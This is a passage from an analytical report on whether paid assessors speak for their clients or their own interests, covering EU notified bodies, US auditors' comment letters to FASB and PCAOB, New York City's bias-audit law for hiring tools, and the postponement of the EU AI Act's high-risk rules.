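Team-NB also questioned the €2.1 billion that the Commission expected to save on conformity assessment. Notified bodies together earned only €475 million in 2024, about 0.28% of the value of the EU's device market. The comparison is useful but omits what manufacturers spend preparing for assessments. Schlemmer acknowledged that this work probably costs more than surveillance by notified bodies.

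Team-NB's objection to discounts was more plainly commercial. It argued that a small company's device takes as much work to assess as a large company's, and sometimes more, so the discount would reduce notified bodies' income without reducing their workload. The European Parliament planned to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

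### How far to trust the notified bodies

Team-NB lists protecting its members' "legal and commercial interests" among its aims. The law firm Bristows called it a trade association in *Team-NB issues a cry for help and some slight relief* (2021) and compared its warning about workload with MedTech Europe's repeated calls for delay. Until 2023, both associations wanted relief from the original deadline, so a regulator could reasonably have wondered whether Team-NB was speaking for its members' clients.

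Team-NB opposed many of the lighter rules for manufacturers in the 2025 proposal, which an industry proxy would have welcomed. This suggests that its positions follow its own members' interests more closely than their clients'. The extension spared notified bodies an impossible workload and kept their clients' products on the market, whereas the proposed revision would take work away from notified bodies. Schlemmer said that some of the smaller bodies could go bankrupt.

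Notified bodies supplied honest data but had an interest in the outcome. They were most reliable about things they could count, such as certificates, staff and review times, and their main forecast held up well. Their explanations for the slow transition were less reliable, since they had a reason to blame manufacturers and regulators. The regulators were right to use their figures, but should have done more to check their account of late and incomplete applications.

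There is little evidence that the implant scandal weakened the notified bodies' influence on questions of capacity. The Commission used their figures, and its deadline for high-risk devices matched their estimate. It could do this without trusting their judgement about safety, and doctors, patients, manufacturers and almost all member states were also asking for urgent action.

The 2025 dispute is different because notified bodies are asking the Commission to trust their judgement about how much inspection is needed to protect patients. The scandal supports their case for unannounced audits, but it also shows that a notified body can miss a serious fraud. Their financial stake is probably the greater obstacle to being believed, since manufacturers pay them for every audit they defend.

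## Audit firms and the rules that bind their clients

Companies choose and pay their financial auditors, much as device makers choose and pay notified bodies. For half a century, auditors have also written to rule-makers about proposed rules, and the letters are public. Researchers can therefore check hundreds of letters for loyalty to clients instead of judging one dispute at a time.

### What a comment letter can show

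Two American bodies receive many of these letters. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes accounting standards, the rules for how companies prepare their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes auditing standards, the rules for how auditors check those accounts. Each body publishes draft standards, invites anyone to comment by a deadline, and then adopts, revises or drops them.

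To compare auditors with clients, a researcher can code each letter as for or against a draft and count how often an auditor and its client take the same side. But a high count may mean little. Suppose 80% of auditors and 80% of companies oppose a draft. Even if no auditor cares what its client thinks, about two-thirds of the pairs will agree:

P(same side) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Even agreement well above that level would not prove that auditors follow their clients. Both may have noticed the same flaw, or the auditor may have persuaded the client.

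Coding the letters also takes judgement, because a letter may praise a draft's purpose but attack its details. Buckmaster, Durkee and Stiner pointed out in *A Note On The Reliability Of Accounting Lobbying Studies* that none of the existing studies of FASB letters had reported whether different readers coded them the same way.

### Whose interests the letters follow

Watts and Zimmerman (1982) and Puro (1984), in *Audit Firm Lobbying Before the Financial Accounting Standards Board*, each used auditors' letters about six FASB drafts to test whether auditors lobby for the clients who pay them. Allen, Ramanna and Roychowdhury (2014) report in *Auditor Lobbying on Accounting Standards* that both studies concluded auditors followed their own interests more than their clients'. With only six drafts, though, one unusual dispute can change the result.

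Allen and colleagues studied nearly every FASB standard from 1973 to 2006. To separate auditors' loyalty to clients from their fear of lawsuits, they examined reliability, an issue on which the two motives conflict. Reliability depends largely on whether someone else can verify the figures in the accounts. Companies often want freedom to choose how they report a transaction, but an auditor that fears being sued wants figures it can verify, because those are easier to defend in court.

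The study used 865 letters from the largest audit firms. A computer program extracted every sentence containing a word such as "reliable" or "reliability", and an assistant who didn't know the study's purpose read them. In 98 letters, the auditor warned that the draft would make accounts less reliable. Each warning was scored between 0 and 1, with higher scores for warnings that appeared earlier in the letter. Letters without a warning scored 0.

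A warning might simply be correct, so Allen and colleagues also needed an independent view of the drafts. Two other assistants, with over 30 years' combined experience in accounting and finance, judged whether each draft really would reduce reliability. This benchmark was available for 127 drafts and 737 letters. In simplified form, the analysis then estimated:

score = a + b × benchmark + c × pressure + d × (benchmark × pressure)

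"Pressure" stands for a possible motive, such as the number of recent lawsuits against auditors. The important term is d, which shows whether auditors under greater pressure complain more about drafts that really would reduce reliability.

The value of d was positive for lawsuits and for enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Auditors' warnings also matched the benchmark more closely after American courts made it easier, in 1983, for outsiders to sue negligent auditors. The match weakened after courts and Congress reduced auditors' liability in the 1990s, and strengthened again after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Self-interest seems to have made the letters more informative, because auditors could be sued over the same defect they were warning about.

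Allen and colleagues found no sign that auditors played down their concerns when clients wanted flexibility. They tested whether auditors' concerns varied with how complex their clients' businesses were, whether a draft affected one industry in which the auditor specialised, and how many letters the draft attracted. Only the number of letters made a difference. Auditors raised more concerns about the drafts that drew the most letters, whereas loyalty to clients should have led them to raise fewer.

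This does not prove that auditors ignore their clients. The study used indirect measures of what clients wanted, because reading their requests would have meant coding tens of thousands of letters, and Allen and colleagues warn that it cannot establish causes. The result for "fair value" rules may partly reflect loyalty to clients. These rules replace an asset's original cost with an estimate of its current price. Such estimates can be hard to verify, and auditors warned about reliability more often when a draft extended their use. But their warnings matched the benchmark less closely on these drafts, which Allen and colleagues interpret as a sign that auditors supported fair-value rules. That support fits the liability explanation, because auditing standards limited auditors' responsibility for these estimates, but some clients in banking and asset management also wanted fair-value rules.

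The number of large firms fell from eight to four during the period, and the remaining firms' warnings matched the benchmark more closely. They may have felt more exposed to lawsuits, or less afraid of losing a client to a competitor. The version Allen and colleagues published in 2018 again found an effect from litigation and regulation but none from clients' wish for flexibility. *The Big-4's influence on rules-based accounting standards* (2020) instead examined whether large firms' letters affect how detailed the final rules become.

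### Internal-control audits after Sarbanes-Oxley

The FASB's rules bind companies, while auditing standards bind the auditors themselves. Clients still pay for much of the extra work that auditing standards require, so a dispute over such a standard can show how auditors respond when a rule brings them both duties and fees.

In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. The Act also made companies assess their internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as requiring a second person to approve a large payment. Auditors had to give their own opinion on the controls, and in 2004 the PCAOB told them how in Auditing Standard No. 2.

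Companies led the complaints. Financial Executives International, an association of corporate finance executives, surveyed 217 companies in early 2005 and reported that the first year of compliance had cost them an average of $4.36 million each, including about $1.3 million in auditor fees. In 2003 the SEC had estimated an average of about $91,000 per company. That estimate left out auditor fees and covered many smaller companies, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap was still large. Small companies objected that they could least afford the work, and in 2006 an SEC advisory committee recommended exempting many of them.

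The large audit firms defended the audits as useful and expected costs to fall once companies had set up their systems. A survey they commissioned found that costs fell considerably in the second year. Neither that survey nor the one from the companies' association was neutral, because the firms earned a lot from the audits and the association represented the companies paying for them.

The PCAOB's own findings were more useful. It reported in 2005 that many first-year audits had been inefficient, which meant that both auditors' caution and the wording of the standard were driving up the cost. After monitoring the audits, it concluded that they brought significant benefits but cost far more than expected. This account comes from the Center for Audit Quality (2023), the audit firms' trade body. The PCAOB proposed a replacement standard in December 2006 and adopted it in 2007 as Auditing Standard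 No. 5. The new standard kept the audits but focused them on the most important controls, removed unnecessary steps and let auditors do less at smaller companies. Auditors no longer had to give a separate opinion on how management had assessed its controls.

The companies were therefore right that the first standard was excessive, but it was not impossible to follow, since large companies and their auditors had complied with it for about three years. The audit firms supported a lighter standard once the PCAOB proposed one, but they had not led the campaign for it.

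### The 2023 proposal on breaches of law

In June 2023 the PCAOB proposed a rule that audit firms fought much harder. Under the existing standard, auditors must look for breaches of laws that directly determine figures in the accounts, such as tax and pension laws. They do not normally have to look for breaches of other laws, such as those on pollution or money laundering, although such breaches can lead to fines large enough to hurt investors.

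PCAOB (2023) proposed to drop this distinction. Auditors would identify every law whose breach "could reasonably have a material effect" on the accounts, where "material" means large enough to matter to investors. They would look for information suggesting that the company had broken any of those laws and report what they found to management and the board's audit committee. In *Statement on Proposed Amendments to PCAOB Auditing Standards*, PCAOB board member Thompson argued that the old standard, written in 1988, no longer suited companies that operate in many countries.

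The Center for Audit Quality replied that the requirements "may not be practical or achievable", mainly because of the first step. To decide which laws could matter, an auditor would have to know all the laws that apply to a company, and companies don't usually keep such a list. Auditors are also not lawyers. EY (2023), one of the four largest firms, cited more than 93,000 federal laws and regulations issued between 1995 and 2016, and more than 60,000 sections in California's regulations alone. It added that another part of the proposal might require auditors to monitor the social media accounts of a client's executives.

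EY's totals make the task look harder than it is. A chemical company's auditor would not need to study dairy regulations closely, and EY accepted that many of the laws might not apply to a given client. EY's objection was partly about cost. Its letter shows that auditors already rely on tax specialists to examine clients' tax positions, so they can check compliance with complicated laws when they hire the right people.

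The complaint about the phrase "could reasonably" was stronger. The PCAOB had not defined it, and auditors could not tell whether to consider the risk before or after allowing for a company's own efforts to obey the law. As with California's limit of "no detectable" organisms in ballast water, the rule-maker could fix this with more precise wording. EY suggested replacing "could reasonably have" with "probable", which would make the rule clearer but much narrower. If one in five breaches of a pollution law led to a ruinous fine, the law would probably fall under the PCAOB's wording but not EY's.

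EY also asked the PCAOB to delete a sentence saying that auditors have "a fundamental obligation to protect investors". It feared that some people might expect auditors to depart from auditing standards whenever doing so would help investors. The request was mainly about what others could hold auditors responsible for, and had little to do with whether auditors could find breaches of law.

Both organisations accepted some new duties. The Center for Audit Quality suggested that auditors question a client's compliance officers, read its correspondence with regulators, and concentrate on laws that are fundamental to its business. It also asked for field tests. A trial on a few dozen audits would have been better evidence than a count of California's regulations, because it could have shown how many laws auditors had to consider, how many hours they spent and whether they found anything.

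### Dissenters, clients and investors

The PCAOB's board split three to two, with its only accountants, Duane DesParte and Christina Ho, dissenting. Gibson Dunn's *Another Step in Seeking to Broaden the Scope of Public Company Audits* (2023) called their dissent rare.

In a statement published by the PCAOB, DesParte agreed that auditors should address serious risks to the accounts whichever kind of law was involved, but he objected to a further duty to look for information about breaches. That duty, he argued, seemed to apply to even the smallest breaches and would force auditors to hire many lawyers. He came close to acting as an honest broker, because he told the board which part of the rule to keep and which to rewrite. In another statement published by the PCAOB, Christina Ho called the proposal a "breathtaking expansion" of auditors' responsibilities and warned that the cost would fall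 hardest on smaller audit firms and reduce competition.

The dissenters did not depend on audit clients for fees, so their support made the firms' case more credible. But they came from the same profession, and the firms then quoted them at length, so the letters and the dissents were not independent of each other. Officials outside the profession had raised similar concerns decades earlier. In 1990 the SEC's general counsel objected that a bill on auditors and illegal acts covered far too many kinds of law, and Congress passed a narrower version in 1995.

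Clients made many of the same arguments as their auditors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) complained that the PCAOB had not adequately explained its reasons or analysed costs and benefits. More than 200 company directors and others argued in a joint letter hosted by the Center for Audit Quality that the proposal was too broad, that auditors are not lawyers, and that audits would cost much more without enough benefit.

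A researcher who coded these letters would find almost perfect agreement between auditors and clients, at least partly because the auditors had influenced their clients. According to The Irish Times' *Audit firms fight to block expansion of fraud detection role* (2023), audit firms were asking their clients to oppose the plan and warning them that audit fees would soar, while the Center for Audit Quality asked directors to sign the letter. The directors may well have meant what they signed, since their companies would have paid the higher fees. But a researcher who saw only the letters might conclude that the auditors were speaking for the companies that paid them.

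The number of comment letters is no better a guide to the merits. PCAOB's *Comment Letters for Docket 051* lists 193 individual letters and another 5,987 copies of a form letter, so a tally depends on whether the form letter counts once or thousands of times. The trade body, the Center for Audit Quality, later complained in its *Statement on the PCAOB’s NOCLAR Roundtable Event* (2024) that a public meeting had ignored concerns raised in 78% of the comment letters. Even if the figure is correct, it does not show that those concerns were justified.

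Investors' groups, by contrast, supported the proposal. *NOCLAR Proposal* (2023), a summary of notable comments, reports that the Council of Institutional Investors also wanted auditors to examine companies' whistleblower programmes. Soyoung Ho's *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* (2024) reports that the Consumer Federation of America argued that auditors often miss breaches under the existing standard. The federation cited a study estimating that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that fraud destroyed $830 billion of shareholders' wealth in 2021.

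Those figures show why investors wanted more scrutiny, but not how much fraud the new rule would have uncovered or whether auditors could recognise a breach of pollution law. Investors mostly argued about benefits and auditors about feasibility, so neither side addressed the other's evidence.

### Shelved, then revived

The PCAOB held its public meeting in March 2024 and reopened the comment period for a few weeks. The Center for Audit Quality submitted more data and alternatives, and asked the board to publish a revised proposal before adopting anything.

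In November 2024, shortly after Trump won the presidential election, the PCAOB said it would take no further action on the proposal that year. It had just issued guidance on auditors' existing duties instead. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, called the decision "a total capitulation to the large auditing firms". The election is another possible explanation, because the SEC must approve PCAOB standards and observers doubted it would approve this one in time. The PCAOB never ruled on whether the firms' objections were correct.

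The SEC then removed four of the PCAOB's five board members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, was appointed in January 2026 after 40 years at EY, CPA Practice Advisor's *AIPCA to SEC* noted. In May the new board dropped almost all the rule-making projects it had inherited, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported. But in June it asked the public whether to return to this one, according to Ho's *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (2026).

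By November 2026 the subject was back on the list of current projects. PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* describes a "scalable, risk-based approach" and says staff are still developing a plan. The trade body asked for a risk-based approach in 2023, so the new project may suit the firms better than the old proposal did. Logothetis knows from experience what auditors can do, but investors have reason to ask whether a former EY partner will test EY's objections as hard as an outsider would.

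### Clients, liability and fees

Auditors' behaviour in these cases helps to separate the three biases an assessor may have. For each bias, the table shows what auditors would do if it were their only one.

| Motive | Accounting rules that give clients freedom but are hard to verify | Internal-control audits, which brought large fees | The 2023 proposal, which would have added both fees and liability |
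|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing clients | Play down the problem | Oppose | Oppose |
| Avoiding liability | Warn about the problem | Accept if the added risk is small | Oppose |
| Earning fees | No clear preference | Support | Support |
| What the large firms did | Warned more when lawsuits were common | Defended the audits, then supported a lighter standard | Opposed the main requirements |

Loyalty to clients explains only the last column well, and fear of liability explains it equally well. The 2023 letters alone therefore cannot establish whether the firms were acting as industry proxies. The earlier evidence makes it less likely that they were, because auditors showed no measurable tendency to follow their clients on accounting standards and defended internal-control audits that their clients disliked.

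Fees alone don't explain the firms' behaviour either, since they opposed a proposal that they expected to raise fees. An assessor that turns down paid work normally deserves some extra credit, but these firms deserve less of it because the work carried a risk of lawsuits and penalties that might have cost more than the fees.

The firms may also have been right. Accountants know how to check financial controls, but not how to judge whether a factory has broken pollution law. A regulator could test how much of the objection was about liability by offering to protect auditors from damages if they carried out a defined set of checks in good faith. If the firms then agreed to do the work, liability had been the main obstacle. If they still said they could not do it, even with protection and full payment for the lawyers they needed, the regulator would have much better reason to believe them.

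## Bias auditors and New York City's hiring law

In 2021 New York City banned employers from using automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor had checked them for bias within the past year. Hardly anyone had done a legally required audit of an AI system before. The city's calculation also gives erratic results for small groups. The auditing firms that commented on the draft rules criticised the law, even though it would bring them customers.

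The law, Local Law 144, covers tools such as software that scores CVs or recorded interviews. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool with poor results if it publishes them. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The impact ratio

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the number at the centre of each audit:

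impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

Suppose the highest selection rate is 40%. A group of ten people with two selected has a rate of 20% and a ratio of 0.5. One more selection lifts the ratio to 0.75, and another lifts it to 1. Even if every member of the group has the same 40% chance of being selected as everyone else, its ratio will fall below 0.8 about 38% of the time. For a group of 100, this happens about 4% of the time.

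The department's own worked example has this problem. It includes 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected seven, for a ratio of 0.789. An eighth selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90.

### From the first draft to the final rule

The department, which enforces the law, published a first draft of its rules in September 2022. After heavy public comment, it postponed enforcement from January to April 2023, according to JD Supra's *New York City Updates Proposed Rules*. It issued a second draft in December 2022, held a hearing in January 2023 and adopted the final rule in April. The rule took effect in July.

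New York City's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* contains the letters about the second draft. The table summarises the main positions on four disputed points.

| Issue | Auditing firms | Employers and vendors | Civil society | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small categories | Asked for a minimum sample size | Asked for a minimum, or for no combined categories | Noted the lack of a cut-off | Auditors may leave categories below 2% of the data out of the ratios |
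| Missing race or sex data | Asked whether they could estimate it | Said many applicants do not disclose it; some wanted an "unknown" category | Warned about privacy if audits covered traits such as disability | Auditors leave these people out of the ratios, and employers publish how many there are |
| Test data (any data not from real use of the tool) | Wanted a stricter definition | Often wanted to use it freely | Wanted employers to supply all their own records | Allowed only when real records are too few; definition unchanged |
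| Independent auditor | Supported a ban on in-house auditors | Wanted in-house auditors | Supported the ban and asked for professional standards | Ban kept, no professional standards |

In its list of changes, the department credits the comments in general, without naming anyone. Holistic AI, an auditing firm, had cited federal guidance that exempts groups below 2% of the labour force from this kind of analysis. Sapia.ai, which sells interview software, had mentioned 2% as an arbitrary example. The department may have taken the figure from either letter or directly from the federal guidance.

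Anyone can check the arithmetic, as with the sampling problem in ballast water, so it matters little who persuaded the city. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which sold neither audits nor software, raised the same problem.

### What the 2% rule changes

A percentage cutoff doesn't solve this problem well, because the effect of chance depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the data. In the department's second worked example, 2% of the 168 applicants is between three and four people, so the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women stay in the calculation. Their ratio is 0.67, and one more high score would raise it to 1.

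Large employers have the opposite problem. In a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital group NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications in one year. An auditor could leave a group of 7,000 people out of an audit that size, even though the group's ratio would be quite reliable.

An auditor who leaves out a group must explain why, and the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. Readers can then work out the ratio themselves, so the exclusion hides little about that group.

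Leaving out a tiny group can change the other groups' ratios much more. Suppose 500 people apply, and the tool selects four of the five people in a tiny group, 45% of one large group and 40% of another. With the tiny group included, the highest selection rate is 80% and the second large group's ratio is 0.5, but that ratio rises to 0.89 if the auditor leaves the tiny group out. Leaving it out is sensible here, but the auditor who makes that choice usually works for the employer or the vendor.

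### Missing, invented and borrowed data

BSA, a software trade association, described an employer with 1,000 applicants, of whom 250 do not disclose their race or sex. If the other 750 are half men and half women, and the tool selects 40% of each, the published ratio for women is 1. But if all 250 undisclosed applicants were women and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.6. That case is extreme, but readers cannot rule it out from the ratio alone. Publishing the number of applicants with missing data at least warns readers that the ratio could be wrong.

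The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BSA argued that auditors should be able to use test data because employers' real records might be hard to collect and would expose private information. Resolution Economics, a consulting firm that advises employers on these tools, warned that someone could construct test data to make a biased tool look fair. It suggested checking test data against outside benchmarks. The department kept real records as the default and added examples of when test data were acceptable, but set no standard for their quality. The audit summary must explain how the auditor obtained any test data.

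Employers may also share an audit that pools their records. ADP, which sells hiring and payroll software, welcomed this because separate audits would burden small businesses. Resolution Economics warned, for example, that a tool could be audited using records from hiring nurses and air traffic controllers, and a company that had never used the tool could then cite that audit when hiring truck drivers. The final rule still lets a first-time user rely entirely on other employers' records.

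### Who may be an auditor

The first draft would have let a company's own staff do the audit if they had not helped develop or use the tool. The second draft excluded them, along with anyone who had a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The auditing firm BABL AI and Resolution Economics praised the change, which also protected them from competition.

The job site Indeed argued most directly that the requirement was unworkable. It estimated that the United States had about 200 qualified bias auditors, too few to meet demand, and predicted that employers would have to switch off their tools while they waited. TechNet, a technology trade association, also warned of a backlog. Auditing firms had little commercial reason to announce a shortage. Indeed and TechNet both proposed allowing in-house auditors, but the department kept its ban on them. Few employers later published audits, so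 the prediction was never really tested.

BSA's stronger argument was that companies could shop around for a convenient auditor if there were no common standards. But in-house auditors would have had no common standards either. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asked the city to set professional standards for auditors, and the final rule contains none.

Jiahao Chen, who commented as an individual, pointed out that an auditor could meet the definition of independence and still sign a contract that let the client choose the tests or approve the results before publication. Chen also asked whether an audit fee counted as a financial interest. The final definition does not mention fees.

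### Bias that the audit can miss

For tools that give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no, the first draft required auditors to compare groups' average scores. The second draft required them to compare the share of each group that scored above the overall median. TruEra, which had recommended a similar change in October 2022, welcomed the revision.

Holistic AI, Indeed and others objected that employers rarely select everyone above the median. In Indeed's example, two groups had almost the same median score and the ratio was 0.955, but it fell to 0.214 if the employer took only people who scored above 70. The department kept the median, although Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, had proposed reporting the ratio at several cut-offs, which auditors could calculate from the same data.

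This objection deserves weight because acting on it would have made the audit more revealing with little added burden. The argument did not rest on making the audit easier for employers to pass, although Indeed also complained that the median could penalise employers with more generous cut-offs.

The rule also leaves unclear whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Credo AI showed that this choice can change the result. If a tool and the recruiters who use it each have an impact ratio of 0.81, both clear the 0.8 mark, but their combined ratio is about 0.66.

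Auditors also do not have to check whether a tool identifies good employees. Chen noted that a tool that chose people by tossing a coin would show no systematic bias. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practising auditors who had worked under the law, calls purely mathematical views of bias insufficient.

### Which tools the law covers

Local Law 144 applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The first draft narrowed this to three cases: the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to "overrule or modify" another conclusion. The second draft deleted "or modify", and the final rule also omitted it.

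BABL AI told the city that employers very rarely used tools in any of these ways. Recruiters usually see a score alongside a CV and other information, and few employers record how much weight each item gets. The New York Civil Liberties Union noted that an employer could avoid an audit of two tools by giving them equal weight.

Auditing firms had a commercial reason to want a broader definition, but the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, and two city council members made much the same argument. The law firm Gibson Dunn, writing for an unnamed client, wanted the definition narrowed further to exclude software that sorts or filters candidates. The department made no further change to the three cases.

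It did widen a related definition. The second draft covered only machine-learning tools whose developers had refined them with certain tests, including cross-validation, which checks a model on data held back from its training. HireVue, which sells interview software, warned that a developer could avoid the law by skipping that step. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, raised the same concern, and the final rule dropped the condition. HireVue was asking for broader coverage of its own industry, which makes its warning more credible, though it may also have wanted its competitors to face the same duties.

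### What employers did

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the new regime. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. They also concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt.

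For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for published audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. An outsider could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law, because some may not have used a covered tool. Almost all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

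Jacob Metcalf, a co-author of both studies, had signed a letter in January 2023 warning that the definition would exempt most tools. The interviews may therefore partly reflect an existing view of the law, but other researchers can repeat the count of published audits.

The New York State Comptroller audits public bodies and did not sell bias audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's December 2025 review called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, whereas the city department that enforces the law had found one. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that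 the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026) listed the Comptroller's findings on enforcement among three notable developments in the regulation of AI in employment. Another was an Illinois law, in force since January, that prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions.

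### A workable audit or an easy escape

The measurement changes mostly made the audit more workable. Auditors no longer have to calculate a ratio for every tiny category, and readers get the group sizes and the number of people with missing data. Companies gained some flexibility from the loose definition of test data and from shared audits, but they must still publish where the data came from.

The definition of a covered tool gave companies a much easier way out, because an employer can avoid the audit by deciding that its recruiters give more weight to something other than the tool's output. The auditing firms had opposed that definition. They agreed with employers about small samples, and were right about the arithmetic. They disagreed with employers about in-house auditors and the scope of the law, but their position on both would also have brought them more work. None of these disputes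 tested whether the firms would report a problem when doing so would lose them business.

A reasonable argument for the narrower definition is that it spared employers from paying to audit simple search or scheduling software. But the city could have exempted that software without making the law depend on how much weight recruiters give a score. TruEra and ORCAA, another auditing firm, had suggested listing typical uses that the law did or did not cover. With such a list, an inspector could start by asking what the software does.

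## Testing bodies and the postponement of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules

Hiring software, which New York made employers audit, also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act's heaviest duties for such software were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect six days before that date and postponed them by 16 months. Companies and testing bodies had both warned that Europe was not ready. Companies asked for more time or a different regime, while testing bodies asked mainly for firm dates, easier designation and a secure role in the checks.

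### What the rules require

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, train and test it on suitable data, document how it works and ensure that it keeps logs. The system must be accurate, robust and hard to attack, and people must be able to oversee it. The provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for tasks such as testing the software and reporting serious incidents.

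The Act applies these duties to AI in sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. It also applies them to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, if the AI affects safety or is itself the product, and other EU laws already require an outside check of the product. The duties for sensitive uses were to start in August 2026 and those for products in August 2027.

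Among the sensitive uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body. For products, the procedure depends on the product's own law, and some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the European Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Late AI standards therefore push more products and biometric systems towards notified bodies. The European Union kept this arrangement in 2026 and confirmed that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself make a notified body compulsory.

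### Why the original dates looked unworkable

The European Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Member states were late in naming the authorities that enforce the Act and the bodies that assess conformity. There were no harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements, and companies were still waiting for guidance. The Commission argued that these delays could significantly raise the cost of compliance and slow innovation.

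*AI omnibus* (2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, cited a November 2025 report from the committee that writes the AI standards. The committee expected only a few standards to be ready by mid-2026 and several not until late 2026 or 2027. Member states should have named their enforcement authorities by August 2025, but few had finished. Several authorities did not expect to be able to enforce the rules fully before 2027.

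These delays were real and easy to check. In July 2026, the recitals of the new regulation still described the standards as late. Companies' own experts help write such standards, so industry had some responsibility for finishing them, but DIGITALEUROPE attributed the slow progress to the subject's novelty and complexity.

It is less clear that the delays made compliance impossible, a claim DIGITALEUROPE came close to making. Harmonised standards are voluntary, as BSI (2026), a British certification group with a notified body in the Netherlands, noted in its position paper on the proposal. A company selling hiring software could have read the Act, tested its product and documented the results as best it could. It would have risked an authority later disagreeing with its methods, and it might have had to redo the work once a standard appeared. These risks made compliance more expensive and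 less certain, which is also how the Commission described the problem.

Some of the postponed duties did not depend on a technical standard, such as the requirement that employers tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The EU could have started the simpler duties on time and postponed the rest, much as California's staff once proposed leaving only viruses out of the ballast water limits. The European Commission prepared no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options that it could meaningfully compare, although a partial start was one such option.

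### The readiness test

The European Commission proposed that the rules for sensitive uses start six months after it declared that enough standards, specifications or guidance were available, and the rules for products twelve months after. Without a declaration, the rules would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

If the Commission had declared on 1 March 2027 that everything was ready, the rules would have started on 1 September 2027 for sensitive uses and on 1 March 2028 for products. A declaration in July 2027 would not have changed the start date for sensitive uses, because six months later was already past their final date of 2 December 2027. A declaration could therefore bring the rules forward from the final dates but not delay them.

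BSI opposed this link to standards. It argued that notified bodies would hesitate to invest in AI expertise if nobody knew when the rules would start, and that delay left people without the Act's protections for longer. It wanted any postponement to be short and clearly defined, and supported the final dates as "hard backstops". DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to make the final dates the default. It said companies needed at least 12 months to adapt after the EU formally recognised a standard, and that the Commission's test could have given them only six.

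Fixed dates made planning easier for both groups, but they ruled out an earlier start and so guaranteed the longest delay the proposal allowed. BSI's argument about investment supports fixed dates in general, but its argument about protecting people supports earlier ones.

### What companies wanted

In its *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026), the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe asked for the rules to start two years after a formal declaration that standards, guidance and notified bodies' capacity were all in place. It proposed no latest start date, and it considered even August 2028 unrealistic for companies still adapting to the 2017 device rules. Its German counterpart, BVMed, had asked in 2025 for at least 24 more months.

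MedTech Europe's plan could have led to a stalemate. The rules would have had no date until notified bodies had hired enough specialists, but without a firm date, those bodies would have had little reason to hire them, as in the medical device transition.

Both associations also wanted to change how the Act applied to products. The Act divides EU product laws into two lists. Its requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, such as medical devices, toys and radio equipment. For products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements take effect only after the EU writes them into the product's own law. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to move every product law to Section B. MedTech Europe wanted to move the laws on medical devices and diagnostic tests, as the Commission had proposed in a separate package in December 2025.

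Companies had a reasonable case for the move. A device maker already has to manage risks and keep technical files under device law, and similar duties under the AI Act could make it do some of that work twice. DIGITALEUROPE added that notified bodies for these products might be unable or unwilling to seek a second designation under the AI Act. MedTech Europe said the AI requirements would still apply in full through device law, but that would be true only once the EU had written them into that law.

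### What the testing bodies wanted

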